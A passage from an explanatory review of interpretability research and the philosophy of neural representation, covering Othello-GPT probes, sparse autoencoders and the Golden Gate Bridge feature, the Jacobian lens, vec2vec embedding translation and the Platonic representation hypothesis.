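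With linear maps, by contrast, accuracy in the largest model came close to perfect only after full training and roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that linear maps show what the network really computes, but they say they can't justify it formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself. They call the choice of maps a dilemma because restricting the maps may miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly, while allowing any map makes the method uninformative.

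A partial reason to start with linear maps is that a unit receives a weighted sum of earlier activations, so anything a weighted sum can pick out is available to the next layer in one step. Information that only a deep nonlinear map can extract might never be available to the network. This reasoning does not prove that networks use only linear representations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a large pretrained language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do contain some. The paper connects the choice of maps to the question of which operations on a network should count as evidence that it implements an algorithm.

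Linear maps can also be misleading. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them link causally unrelated features, which together behave like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations, a more restricted kind of linear map, have less freedom to create such links, but they fail on tasks that need more flexible maps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even perfect agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is. Locating the variables requires a further condition that assigns each one its own separate part of the network.

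Generalization may be a better test than linearity. A lookup table needs an entry for every case, so it should fail on cases its makers didn't include. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with different names, accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Li and colleagues' unreachable boards are a similar test, and Othello-GPT passed. Nanda and colleagues' edits are also much simpler than the nonlinear maps, because each adds one fixed list of numbers. The evidence for a board in Othello-GPT is therefore far stronger than the evidence for an algorithm that only a complicated map can find.

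### How much of a world model?

Many researchers describe Othello-GPT as having a *world model*, an internal representation of what its data describe. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all seven learned the layout of the board. Yuan and Søgaard matched the models' features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy, and the features were very similar across models. This makes it unlikely that the original result was specific to one network.

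Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, are more sceptical. They point out that if a probe can find several possible boards in a network's activations, the probe's accuracy doesn't show which of them the network uses. They therefore test what a network does when it has to learn something new from a few examples. In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers give every board a random label, 0 or 1, train the network further on a few labelled sequences, and look at how it labels the others. They then repeat this with new random labels. A network that generalizes from the board should give the same label to sequences that end in the same board, and should often give different labels to sequences that end in different ones. The researchers don't have to choose between "black" and "mine", because the test depends only on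 whether two boards are the same.

The networks showed only a weak tendency to generalize in this way. They more often treated boards alike if the same moves were legal next. Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in a transformer trained on the orbits of planets. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions implied nonsensical laws of gravity that varied with the data used.

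These results don't show that Othello-GPT lacks a representation of the board. Two boards with the same legal moves now can have different legal moves later, so a network that predicts whole games well must track more than the current legal moves. The edits also show that its representation of the board affects the moves it predicts. But that representation may have a narrower role than the phrase "world model" suggests. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the network often computes the legal moves before the layer where the full board becomes readable. They suspect that it uses simpler methods for nearly full boards, although editing the board representation still changes its predictions in those positions.

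Harding's condition of use refers to a particular task. *Representation in large language models* argues that a general account of representation should avoid this dependence, but Othello-GPT is a reason to keep the reference to a task. Its activations represent the board for choosing legal moves, yet the network makes surprisingly little use of them when it has to learn something new about the same board.

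## Labelled features inside language models

Researchers studying Othello-GPT knew what to look for because the rules of the game determine which facts about the board matter. Nobody has a list of the facts that matter for a large language model, which may need facts about bridges, verb tenses, bugs in code and much else. Researchers therefore often let an algorithm pick out patterns in the activations first, and then look for a name that fits each pattern.

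### Sparse autoencoders

A transformer keeps a running list of activations for each token, and every layer adds to it. Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a *direction*, a fixed pattern of activations that the network can add in larger or smaller amounts. They also assume *superposition*, where the network uses more directions than the list has activations. This is possible because a long list has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere little when only a few are present at once.

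A *sparse autoencoder* is a small separate network that tries to find these directions. It approximates a list of activations x by adding up a few entries from a long dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, …:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each strength fᵢ is the activation of one of the autoencoder's own units, which take x as input and turn negative sums into zero. Training adjusts the directions and the weights to minimise this loss, averaged over many tokens:

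‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The squared distance measures how badly the sum reconstructs the activations. The rest is a penalty for using directions, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ of each direction because otherwise the autoencoder could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by doubling every direction and halving every strength.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4). The sum 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) reconstructs them exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. So does 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which uses a single direction and has a penalty of only 5λ. If this pattern is common in the data, training favors a dictionary that contains (0.6, 0.8). Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a *feature*.

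Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders of three sizes on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from their employer, Anthropic. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. In each autoencoder, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations. About 65% of the largest autoencoder's features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, while nearly 12 million did.

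### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. For one feature in the largest dictionary, almost all of these texts mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions activate it more weakly. Pictures of the bridge activate it too, even though Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on text.

Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well about a thousand activating texts fit the feature's name. The texts that activated the feature strongly all fit well. But this feature and a few others were chosen because their interpretations were straightforward, so the ratings don't indicate how well a typical name fits.

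The ratings also don't show whether the feature activates every time the bridge comes up. Measuring that is harder because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a later edition of the same paper, reports one basic check. The opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge activates the feature strongly in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese and Korean. No other feature has a higher average activation on any of these sentences.

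All this evidence concerns what activates the feature, but the name could also be right because of what the feature does. *Steering* tests this by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when researchers strengthened the bridge feature, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge.

Either kind of evidence can occur without the other. A "cat" unit might respond to text about cats, but turning it up would have no effect if its outgoing weights were all zero. Adding some direction to a model's activations might make it write about the bridge even though no text about the bridge produces that direction.

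Even for a feature that passes both tests, the best vector for reading it may differ from the best vector for steering with it. Suppose "bridge" has the direction (1, 0), "fog" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the activations contain an amount b of the first and g of the second. Adding (1, 0) steers correctly because it raises b by 1 without changing g. But using (1, 0) as a probe gives b + 0.6g, so fog would be misread as some bridge. The probe (1, −0.75) gives exactly b. Sparse autoencoders can allow for this difference because they have separate weights for reading and writing a feature.

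Steering can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that changing activations along a chosen direction can have the expected effect on behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway. The network ordinarily produces that behaviour in another way. Experimenters can also make a feature much stronger than any ordinary text would. It helps to also remove the feature when it is naturally active and check that this impairs the model's handling of the bridge and little else.

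### Structure that the network doesn't use

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, raised a more general objection in 2025. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that autoencoders and similar methods are likely to find features of the activations rather than features of the model. Features of the activations describe the statistical patterns in a layer as briefly as possible. Features of the model are the quantities that its computations work with, so a diagram of cause and effect within the network is simplest when it uses them.

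Some patterns in a network's activations come from the data. For example, if a network adds two numbers, and the second number in its data always happens to be the square of the first, the activations lie on a parabola. None of the network's weights depend on the parabola, though a researcher might think it important.

An autoencoder may also divide up a real pattern differently from the network. If the activations lie along a curve, an autoencoder with 500 features can cut it into 500 short segments. The network might use only 100 directions, most of them in the parts of the curve where its task requires precision. Both sets describe the same curve, and a researcher can't tell from the activations alone which one later layers use.

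The autoencoder's loss can even favour the wrong features. Suppose a network has four perpendicular directions of length 1, for blue, red, square and circle, and later layers read colour and shape separately. The activations for a blue square are the sum of the blue and square directions, so a dictionary of colours and shapes has a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with one direction for each combination has a penalty of only about 1.41λ, because the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1 has length √2. Training therefore favours a "blue square" feature, although no later layer treats blue squares as a distinct category. The Apollo researchers acknowledge that colours and shapes would be the sparser choice in other arrangements. But sparsity is no guide to which features are right in either case, since combinations might be more convenient for the network's later computations.

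The last example is a layer of ten units that together approximate x². The next layer uses only one weighted sum of the ten activations. But the activations also vary in other directions as x changes, and only the outgoing weights show which direction is useful. A larger layer might have 40,000 units and compute 80,000 functions, each spread over ten units, so the average unit would help compute 20 functions. The unused directions would be especially misleading there, because they activate on related inputs and so would seem to have sensible names.

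Several readers replied that interventions can identify the features that matter, because if changing a feature has the expected effect on the output, the network uses that feature. The Apollo researchers answered that one first has to know what effect to expect, and that an intervention may not distinguish the direction the network uses from a nearby one. They conceded that their argument isn't decisive, which is why the title includes "may be".

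Another reader thought it hardly mattered whether an autoencoder finds "red" or "red square", because either name translates the network's activity into human concepts, and one could work out the influence of "red" from the influence of "red square" and "red circle". One author replied that this would equally justify studying single units, which describe the activations without any reconstruction error. The reader is right if the aim is only to find out what information a layer contains. But on a computational role view of meaning, "red square" is the wrong name for a feature if everything downstream responds to redness and squareness separately. On a causal view, the name may be correct, since red squares activate the feature.

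### Random networks and faint features

If names can come from patterns in the data, a network that has learned nothing should also have nameable features. Heap and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) by training sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Researchers often have a language model describe a feature from the texts that activate it, then score how well the description fits. The paper reports that such scores don't distinguish trained transformers from random ones.

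A network with random weights still turns different tokens into different activations, so an autoencoder can find a direction that matches the word "bridge". A good fit between a name and the activating texts is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the concept, though this doesn't show that features in trained networks are meaningless. The evidence from other languages and from pictures is stronger, because random weights don't give the English and Chinese names of the bridge similar activations. The steering result is stronger still, because a network with random weights doesn't produce text about any subject.

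Autoencoders may also miss features that a network does use. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on a network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about the same list of zeros and ones. The easy question required only a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one required a complicated function. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs, and computed each answer as a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer. Yet the easy answer accounted for more than 50% of the variation in that layer, and the hard one for only about 5%.

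Many standard analyses would miss the hard answer. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, sorts the inputs by the easy answer and shows almost no trace of the hard one. Even units that carry information about the hard answer usually respond more to the easy one. The activations also closely resemble those of a network trained on the easy question alone. A sparse autoencoder minimises squared error, so it too is biased towards large variations. One that accounts for 65% of the variation could leave out a feature that accounts for 5%.

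Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. Networks tend to learn simple features earlier and represent them more strongly, and training on the hard question first narrowed the gap. Networks can also compute a complicated function in several ways that leave different patterns in the activations. A network that mixes different ways of computing an exclusive-or, for example, spreads the relevant variation over many directions.

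Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of a mismatch between computation and representation. This technique lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The stored values look random to anyone without the key, but they play exactly the role in the calculation that the original numbers would.

### Does every concept have a feature?

The success of autoencoders has encouraged the *strong feature hypothesis*, which holds that everything a network computes consists of operations on directions, and that each direction stands for something people can understand on its own. If so, a complete catalogue of features would fully describe the network, and someone worried about deception could check the catalogue for it.

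It is unclear when a catalogue of features would be complete. A network might have one feature for dogs, one for each breed, or both. A catalogue that kept growing could eventually have a separate entry for every text in the data, and it would then be exhaustive but explain nothing.

Some variables have a role in a computation without representing anything in the input or output. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times has to count the repetitions. If a network kept a count like this, someone who understood the whole procedure could easily say what the count was for, but someone who only read the texts that activated it would probably never guess.

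Naming a feature also doesn't explain how it works. If a network recognises Arabic by activating an "Arabic" feature, we still need to explain how that feature recognises Arabic. It might respond only to the script, in which case Persian would activate it too, or it might respond to the grammar. If using any piece of knowledge required another feature to interpret it, the network would need infinitely many features. Dennett argued that some knowledge must instead be *tacit*, present in what a system does but not explicitly represented anywhere inside it. For example, a chess program may choose a move by searching through thousands of continuations, without any single activation that represents its reason.

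These arguments are a reason not to conclude that a network lacks a concept just because nobody has found a feature for it. They don't cast doubt on the bridge feature, and researchers have found many directions that correlate with a concept and influence behaviour as expected.

### Splitting up the weights

The Apollo researchers propose decomposing the weights instead, since the weights determine everything the network can compute. Suppose a layer turns the inputs x₁ and x₂ into the outputs 2x₁ + x₂ and 4x₁ − x₂. Its four weights can be split into a part that handles x₁ (2 and 4) and a part that handles x₂ (1 and −1). Whenever x₂ is zero, deleting the part for x₂ doesn't change the outputs. In a large network nobody knows the parts beforehand, so an algorithm has to search for a division that makes the whole as simple as possible.

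*Attribution-based parameter decomposition* searches for parts that add up to the original weights, are each simple, and matter as rarely as possible. It estimates how much a part matters for an input from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that part changes slightly. *Stochastic parameter decomposition* instead removes random amounts of the parts that supposedly don't matter for an input and checks that the output stays the same. In 2025, both methods recovered the known parts of small test networks.

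Methods that split up a network's weights are harder to apply to large models, because a network has far more weights than activations. In the discussion of the Apollo argument, a researcher who had worked on such methods also said that training with gradient-based estimates was very brittle.

A successful decomposition would identify a network's computations better than an autoencoder can, but it would not label them. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that someone who knows every weight of a classifier that separates A from B may still not know whether it is safe if they don't know what A and B are. The same weights could be harmless on one set of inputs and dangerous on another.

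### Words that a model is ready to say

Researchers can also start from what an activation does and get its name from that. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that make a language model more likely to say a particular word, now or later in the text. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, begins by measuring how a slight change in the activations h of a middle layer affects the final activations:

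J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The average covers a thousand texts and, within each text, the current token and all later ones. Averaging matters because in a single text, a direction might make a word more likely for reasons specific to that text. Multiplying J by the model's output weights then gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary.

Each direction comes with a name, so nobody has to guess one by reading the texts that activate it. The name still comes from outside the network, since people wrote the table that pairs tokens with strings of letters, but the network's computation determines which entry goes with which direction.

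A direction selected for its effect on output will of course affect output. It is more surprising that these directions also carry steps of reasoning that the model never puts into words. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" contains no mention of spiders, and neither does the answer, "8". Yet "spider" appears in the lens in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, left everything else unchanged, and let the model continue. They made similar swaps in other prompts:

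| Task | Swap | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| legs of the animal that spins webs | spider and ant | 8 | 6 |
| opposite of the Chinese word for "small" | English "big" and "long" | Chinese for "big" | Chinese for "long" |
| famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish and French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| continue the Spanish passage | Spanish and French | Spanish text | Spanish text |
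| notice a French sentence in the Spanish passage | Spanish and French | yes | yes |

On 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the swap produced the intended new answer in 54% of cases for the model Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answers directly, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has worked out "8". This makes it less likely that the swap worked because the "spider" direction already contained a bit of "8".

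A single direction can also serve many different computations. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China", the model answered three prompts about France with China's capital, language and continent. This is close to what conceptual role semantics means by the role of a concept. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers differently, or the directions for number words may not match the ones it uses.

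These directions never account for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activations. To test how much they contribute, Gurnee and colleagues derived a direction for each unspoken step without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the step. They then split this direction into a part made up of lens directions, which held roughly 10–15% of the variation, and a remainder. Over 90 prompts, swapping the lens part produced the intended answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also held the lens directions at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. As in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the amount of variation a direction accounts for is a poor guide to how much it matters.

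The weights are consistent with this account. In the middle layers, the next layer's units amplify lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token, over a wide enough band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero. The model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

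The lens is limited to concepts named by a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Because it averages over many texts, it could also miss a direction whose effect depends heavily on context. The main experiments were on Anthropic's own models.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these directions to a *global workspace*. In the neuroscientific theory of that name, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, which they wrote while the findings were still changing, partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

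The Spanish passage shows how much a direction's role can depend on the task. "Spanish" appears in the lens about equally often whether the model has to name the language, name an author, continue the text or notice a foreign sentence. Replacing it with "French" changes the model's answers to questions about the language and its authors, but the model still writes fluent Spanish. Other activations must keep its grammar and vocabulary Spanish, and a researcher who labelled those activations by the texts that trigger them might well call them "Spanish" too.

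## Matching two sets of vectors without a dictionary

If a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations, we should be able to translate between two systems by comparing their internal relations, without knowing what anything in either system stands for. The easiest relation to compare is distance. A network turns a word or picture into a list of activations, called a *vector*, and the distance between two vectors measures how much they differ.

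Suppose one system has the vectors p, q and r. The distance from p to q is 3, from p to r is 4, and from q to r is 5. A second system has the vectors x, y and z, also with distances 3, 4 and 5. Only p has distances of 3 and 4 to the others, so it must match whichever of x, y and z has the same two distances. The same reasoning matches q and r, so only one matching fits. If all three distances are 4 in both systems, the distances don't distinguish the vectors, and all six possible matchings fit. If the distances are 4, 4 and 5, two matchings fit, because the two vectors that are 5 apart can be swapped.

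Matching therefore depends on asymmetry. If two systems have the same structure, there are as many ways to match them as the structure has automorphisms, including the identity. Someone who knew only which sums hold in two networks that add modulo 113 could match their numbers in 112 ways. The relation must also be one that both systems really have, such as distance between activations. If any relation will do, Newman's objection applies, and any three things can be matched with any other three.

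### State-space semantics

The philosopher Paul Churchland based a theory of meaning, called *state-space semantics*, on relations like these. Each state of a layer with 100 units is a point in a 100-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each unit. In Churchland's theory, a concept is a position or region in such a space, and its content depends on where it lies relative to other concepts. For example, the concept of a cat is close to that of a dog and far from that of a bridge.

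Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that no two people share all the relations among their concepts, because no two people have all the same beliefs. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, illustrate the problem with John, who believes that mushrooms grow from seeds, and Joan, who believes that they grow from spores. If the meaning of "mushroom" depends on all its relations, John and Joan mean different things by it, and what John means changes when someone corrects him. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* describes a version of this objection, aimed at Churchland, that appeals to how much people's histories can differ.

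Fodor thought the natural reply, that the two concepts only have to be similar, was circular. Two people's concepts of George Washington might be similar because they share many beliefs about him. But if those beliefs have identical contents, the explanation still depends on identity of content, and if their contents are merely similar, it assumes the similarity it was meant to explain. The same difficulty arises for positions in a space, because comparing coordinates across two networks seems to require knowing that their axes stand for the same things.

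Fodor and Lepore (1999) also argue in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that similar contents can't replace identical ones. "Nixon is dead" is true if Nixon is dead, but not if he is in a coma on his deathbed, however similar the two conditions are. Someone who wants a diamond may not want an imitation. An animal needs a mind partly to distinguish a landscape with a tiger in it from one without, even though the two can look much alike.

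These are good reasons not to replace sameness of content with similarity in a theory of truth or action. But relations might still identify which of Joan's concepts corresponds to John's concept of a mushroom. *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (Pessin, 1995) accepts that a theory like Churchland's has, in principle, the problems Fodor and Lepore describe, but argues that it can avoid them in practice.

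Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed comparing distances instead of coordinates. Their method is to give two networks the same inputs, calculate the distance between every pair of vectors in each network, and check how well the two lists of distances correlate. If the distances are 3, 4 and 5 in one network and 6, 8 and 10 in the other, the correlation is perfect. The networks can have different numbers of units, and the method doesn't require knowing what any axis stands for. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to name colours from measurements of reflected light, and found similar distances even in networks that received the measurements in different formats. Churchland used their work to defend his theory.

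Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they compare a network's units with measurements of brain activity, since nobody knows which unit corresponds to which measurement. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) addresses this by comparing similarity structures. But similar structures don't imply similar computations, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that such comparisons can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about mechanism.

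This method answers the objection about axes, and it allows for people with somewhat different beliefs, because a correlation can be high without being perfect. However, it relies on a dictionary, since the researchers can line up the two lists of distances only if they know which vectors in the two networks came from the same colour chip.

### Finding the partners

Goldstone and Rogosky wrote an algorithm that has to find the partners itself. It is a small network with one unit for every possible pair, so two systems of 15 concepts need 225 units. The activation C(q, x) stands for how strongly the algorithm matches concept q in one system with concept x in the other. All activations start near 0.5 and change in proportion to

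0.4 × R(q, x) − 0.6 × I(q, x)

R measures how much the rest of the system supports the match between q and x. The algorithm compares each distance from q with each distance from x. If two distances differ by d, it assigns the pair the value e⁻ᵈ, which is 1 when they are equal. It multiplies this value by the current strength of the match between the concepts at the other ends, adds up the results and divides by the number of other concepts. I measures competition from other matches that involve q or x.

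For the triangles with sides 3, 4 and 5, if every activation starts at exactly 0.5, the match between p and its correct partner has a support of 0.68, while p's matches with the other two vectors have only 0.47. As the correct match gets stronger, it adds to the support for the other correct matches. If all three distances are equal, all nine matches have the same support, so only the small random differences in the starting activations could decide between them.

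The algorithm can also separate concepts that look alike at first. In one example, two of five points have the same four distances to the other points, but in a different order. The algorithm still matches both correctly because it also uses the distances among the remaining points. Two vectors are ambiguous only if swapping them, perhaps along with others, leaves every distance unchanged.

To test the algorithm, Goldstone and Rogosky placed points at random in a plane, copied them and shifted the copies slightly. With noise of 0.3%, the algorithm matched all the points correctly less than half the time with three points, 74% of the time with five, and 92% with fifteen. Larger systems were easier to match, even though they offer more ways to go wrong, because each point has more distances that distinguish it. With noise of 0.6%, the algorithm still matched all fifteen points in 17% of trials,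 while a random matching would succeed about once in 1.3 trillion tries.

Relations can therefore be enough to find the right partners, even when the two systems differ. But this experiment was easy in one important way, because the second system was a copy of the first. Moving the points by just 0.6% made a perfect match of all fifteen unlikely, and John's and Joan's beliefs probably differ by more than that. On the other hand, the algorithm uses only one kind of relation, and people's concepts have many.

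Goldstone and Rogosky also gave the algorithm outside help by starting one correct match at 1 instead of 0.5. This match might represent a word that two people both use, or an object that both can see. With fifteen points and 0.6% noise, the algorithm got 31% of the matches right without help. With help, it got far more than 35.6% right, the most it could have reached if the help had fixed only that one match. The gain was larger because each correct match supports the others.

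Goldstone and Rogosky also let the algorithm compare the points' absolute coordinates, as if two people could compare how large or bright things look to them. This outside information worked less well than distances alone, but combining the two worked best. They conclude that outside connections make internal relations more useful, so the two accounts of meaning needn't compete. This is persuasive as an account of how to find matching concepts, though they add that the algorithm can match Joan's concept of a mushroom with John's without connecting either concept to mushrooms.

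### Translating between text embeddings

A *text embedding model* turns a passage into a single vector, and similar passages usually get similar vectors. But two models may give the same passage completely different vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes vec2vec, a method for translating one model's vectors into another's without having both models' vectors for any passage.

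For each pair of models, vec2vec was trained on vectors from two separate sets of a million short English texts, taken from a collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. The translator maps a vector from either model into a shared space, and then into the other model's space. A second network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell translated vectors from real ones, while the translator learns to produce vectors that the discriminator can't tell apart from real ones. Another discriminator is used for the shared space.

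This makes the translated vectors look right as a group, but a translator that exchanged texts about cats with texts about dogs might fool a discriminator too. Training therefore penalises the translator for three other kinds of error:

- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should come out unchanged.
- So should a vector that goes to the other model and back.
- Translation should preserve how similar the vectors are to one another.

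The round trip alone couldn't prevent a swap of cats and dogs, because swapping them twice restores the original. The last penalty helps only if the swap would change some similarities, so, like matching the triangles, it depends on asymmetry.

To measure accuracy, Jha and colleagues translated a passage's vector and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real vectors belonged to the same passage. In the table, a rank of 1 means the right vector was the nearest, and random guessing would give an average rank of about 4,096. CLIP is a model that learned from images as well as text.

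| Translation | Texts | Right vector nearest | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to GTR | similar to the training texts | 91% | 2.6 |
| E5 to GTR | similar to the training texts | 82% | 2.6 |
| GTE to GTR | medical records | 12% | 257 |
| E5 to GTR | medical records | 1% | 1,030 |
| Granite to CLIP | similar to the training texts | 35% | 227 |
| GTE to CLIP | similar to the training texts | 0% | 3,233 |

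Using the GTE vectors without translating them gave an average rank of 4,084, which is no better than chance. But for some pairs of models that share an underlying network, such as GTE and E5, the untranslated vectors were already enough to find the right passage, so vec2vec's success on those pairs is not evidence that it can translate between unrelated models.

The method is also fragile. When Jha and colleagues removed the round-trip penalty, the penalty for changing similarities, or the discriminator in the shared space, the translation from GTE to GTR found almost none of the right vectors. With 50,000 GTE vectors instead of a million, accuracy was 81%, but with 10,000 it was only 1%. Random starting weights mattered too. For two related models, 14 of 15 training runs reached 80% accuracy, but for two unrelated ones only three of 15 did. Jha and colleagues used the best of several runs,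 but someone with no paired passages would have to recognise a successful run without checking its accuracy.

Translated vectors can also reveal what the original texts were about. Jha and colleagues passed translated vectors of 50 company emails to software that reconstructs text from vectors. For some pairs of models, the reconstructions gave away information about as many as 80% of the emails, according to a language model used as the evaluator. For example, the reconstruction of an email about an expense report mentioned an expense statement. The translator found the structure that the two models share, but turning the translated vectors into words also required access to the second model. Because that model can turn any text into a vector, the software could look for a text whose vector was close to the translated one.

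### One model of reality?

Jha and colleagues see vec2vec as support for a strong form of the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learned from text and others from images. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the hypothesis as treating texts and images as partial observations of the same underlying world.

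Huh and colleagues tested the idea with 1,024 images and their captions. They found each image's ten nearest images in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest captions in a language model. The score was the share of neighbours the two lists shared, averaged over all the images. Better language models tended to score higher.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more images and captions. The score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. On average, the two models shared more than one in ten neighbours in the small collection, but fewer than one in a hundred in the large one. In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have only one other car near it, so both models pick that one. In a large collection, the vision model can pick a car seen from the same angle, while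 the language model picks a caption about the same make. Scores for two models of the same kind stayed stable.

The agreement between the vision model and the language model also stayed stable when the number of neighbours counted grew with the collection, reaching 10,000 for a million images. Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and image models share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently. They also found that the advantage of stronger language models levelled off for recent ones.

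Gröger and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite emphasis in another retest, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They point out that large networks can get high similarity scores by chance, particularly if researchers compare many pairs of layers and keep the best score. They estimated how high such scores get when the inputs are paired at random, and corrected for this. The trend for measures of overall structure then largely disappeared, but agreement about neighbours remained. They therefore suggest that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, not on a common geometry. Koepke and colleagues reply that finding the ten nearest of only 1,024 images is also a coarse measure.

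*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates which points are linked from how far apart they are. Among other things, it compares two models' *minimum spanning trees*, which connect all the points with the shortest total length of links. These trees agree even where distances don't, so the models seem to agree on the structure of the whole collection.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains much of the conflict by how strict the tests are. Suppose the distances between three pairs of inputs are 3, 4 and 5 in one model, and 1, 10 and 10.5 between the same pairs in another. Every input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, and the order of the distances is the same, but the distances themselves differ. If two models have the same distances, they must also have the same order and neighbours, but the reverse isn't true.

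Shi and colleagues also found weaknesses in some of the retests. In a larger collection, each input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the fall that Koepke and colleagues found comes at least partly from comparing finer distinctions. About 88% of the links that two spanning trees shared were between nearest neighbours, so the trees add little evidence about overall structure. Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a trend because it applies to the best score over many layers. For one family of language models, it changed the trend with model size from rising (0.68) to falling (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the correction did not change the trend's direction. They conclude that convergence on a common geometry remains an open question.

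Translation doesn't strictly require a common geometry. In the example with 1, 10 and 10.5, the order of the distances alone is enough to find every partner. But the tests on images and captions don't show that anyone could find the partners, since the researchers already know which caption goes with which image. Vec2vec is stronger evidence that partners can be found, though its best results are for pairs of text models. Jha and colleagues also used captions to search for images, using a translator trained only on text. The right image was among the top 16 of 5,000 for 23% of captions, compared with 75% for CLIP. That search depended on CLIP having already learned to connect images with text.

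Even complete convergence between networks wouldn't settle what their vectors represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of similarity can't solve the problem of error that causal theories face. If two networks both respond to foxes at dusk as they do to cats, their vector distances match whether that response stands for "cat" or for "cat or fox at dusk". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that vectors from different sources share structure but sees no reason to describe this in Platonic terms, as convergence on reality. Events in the world aren't a representation, so it is unclear how a representation could converge on them.

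### Colour words without colours

Colour is a good test of what relations can recover, because people's judgments of colour similarity have a well-studied structure. Suppose twelve hues lie at equal distances around a circle. There are 24 ways to relabel them without changing any distance, since one can turn the circle to twelve positions and flip it in each. Identifying red leaves two possible labellings, which are mirror images of each other. Identifying a second hue, other than the one opposite red, leaves only one.

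Real colours are less symmetrical. The purest yellow is light and the purest blue is dark, so exchanging them would change their relations to white and black. If text preserves enough of this structure, a model that has never received an image could place colour words in roughly the right arrangement.

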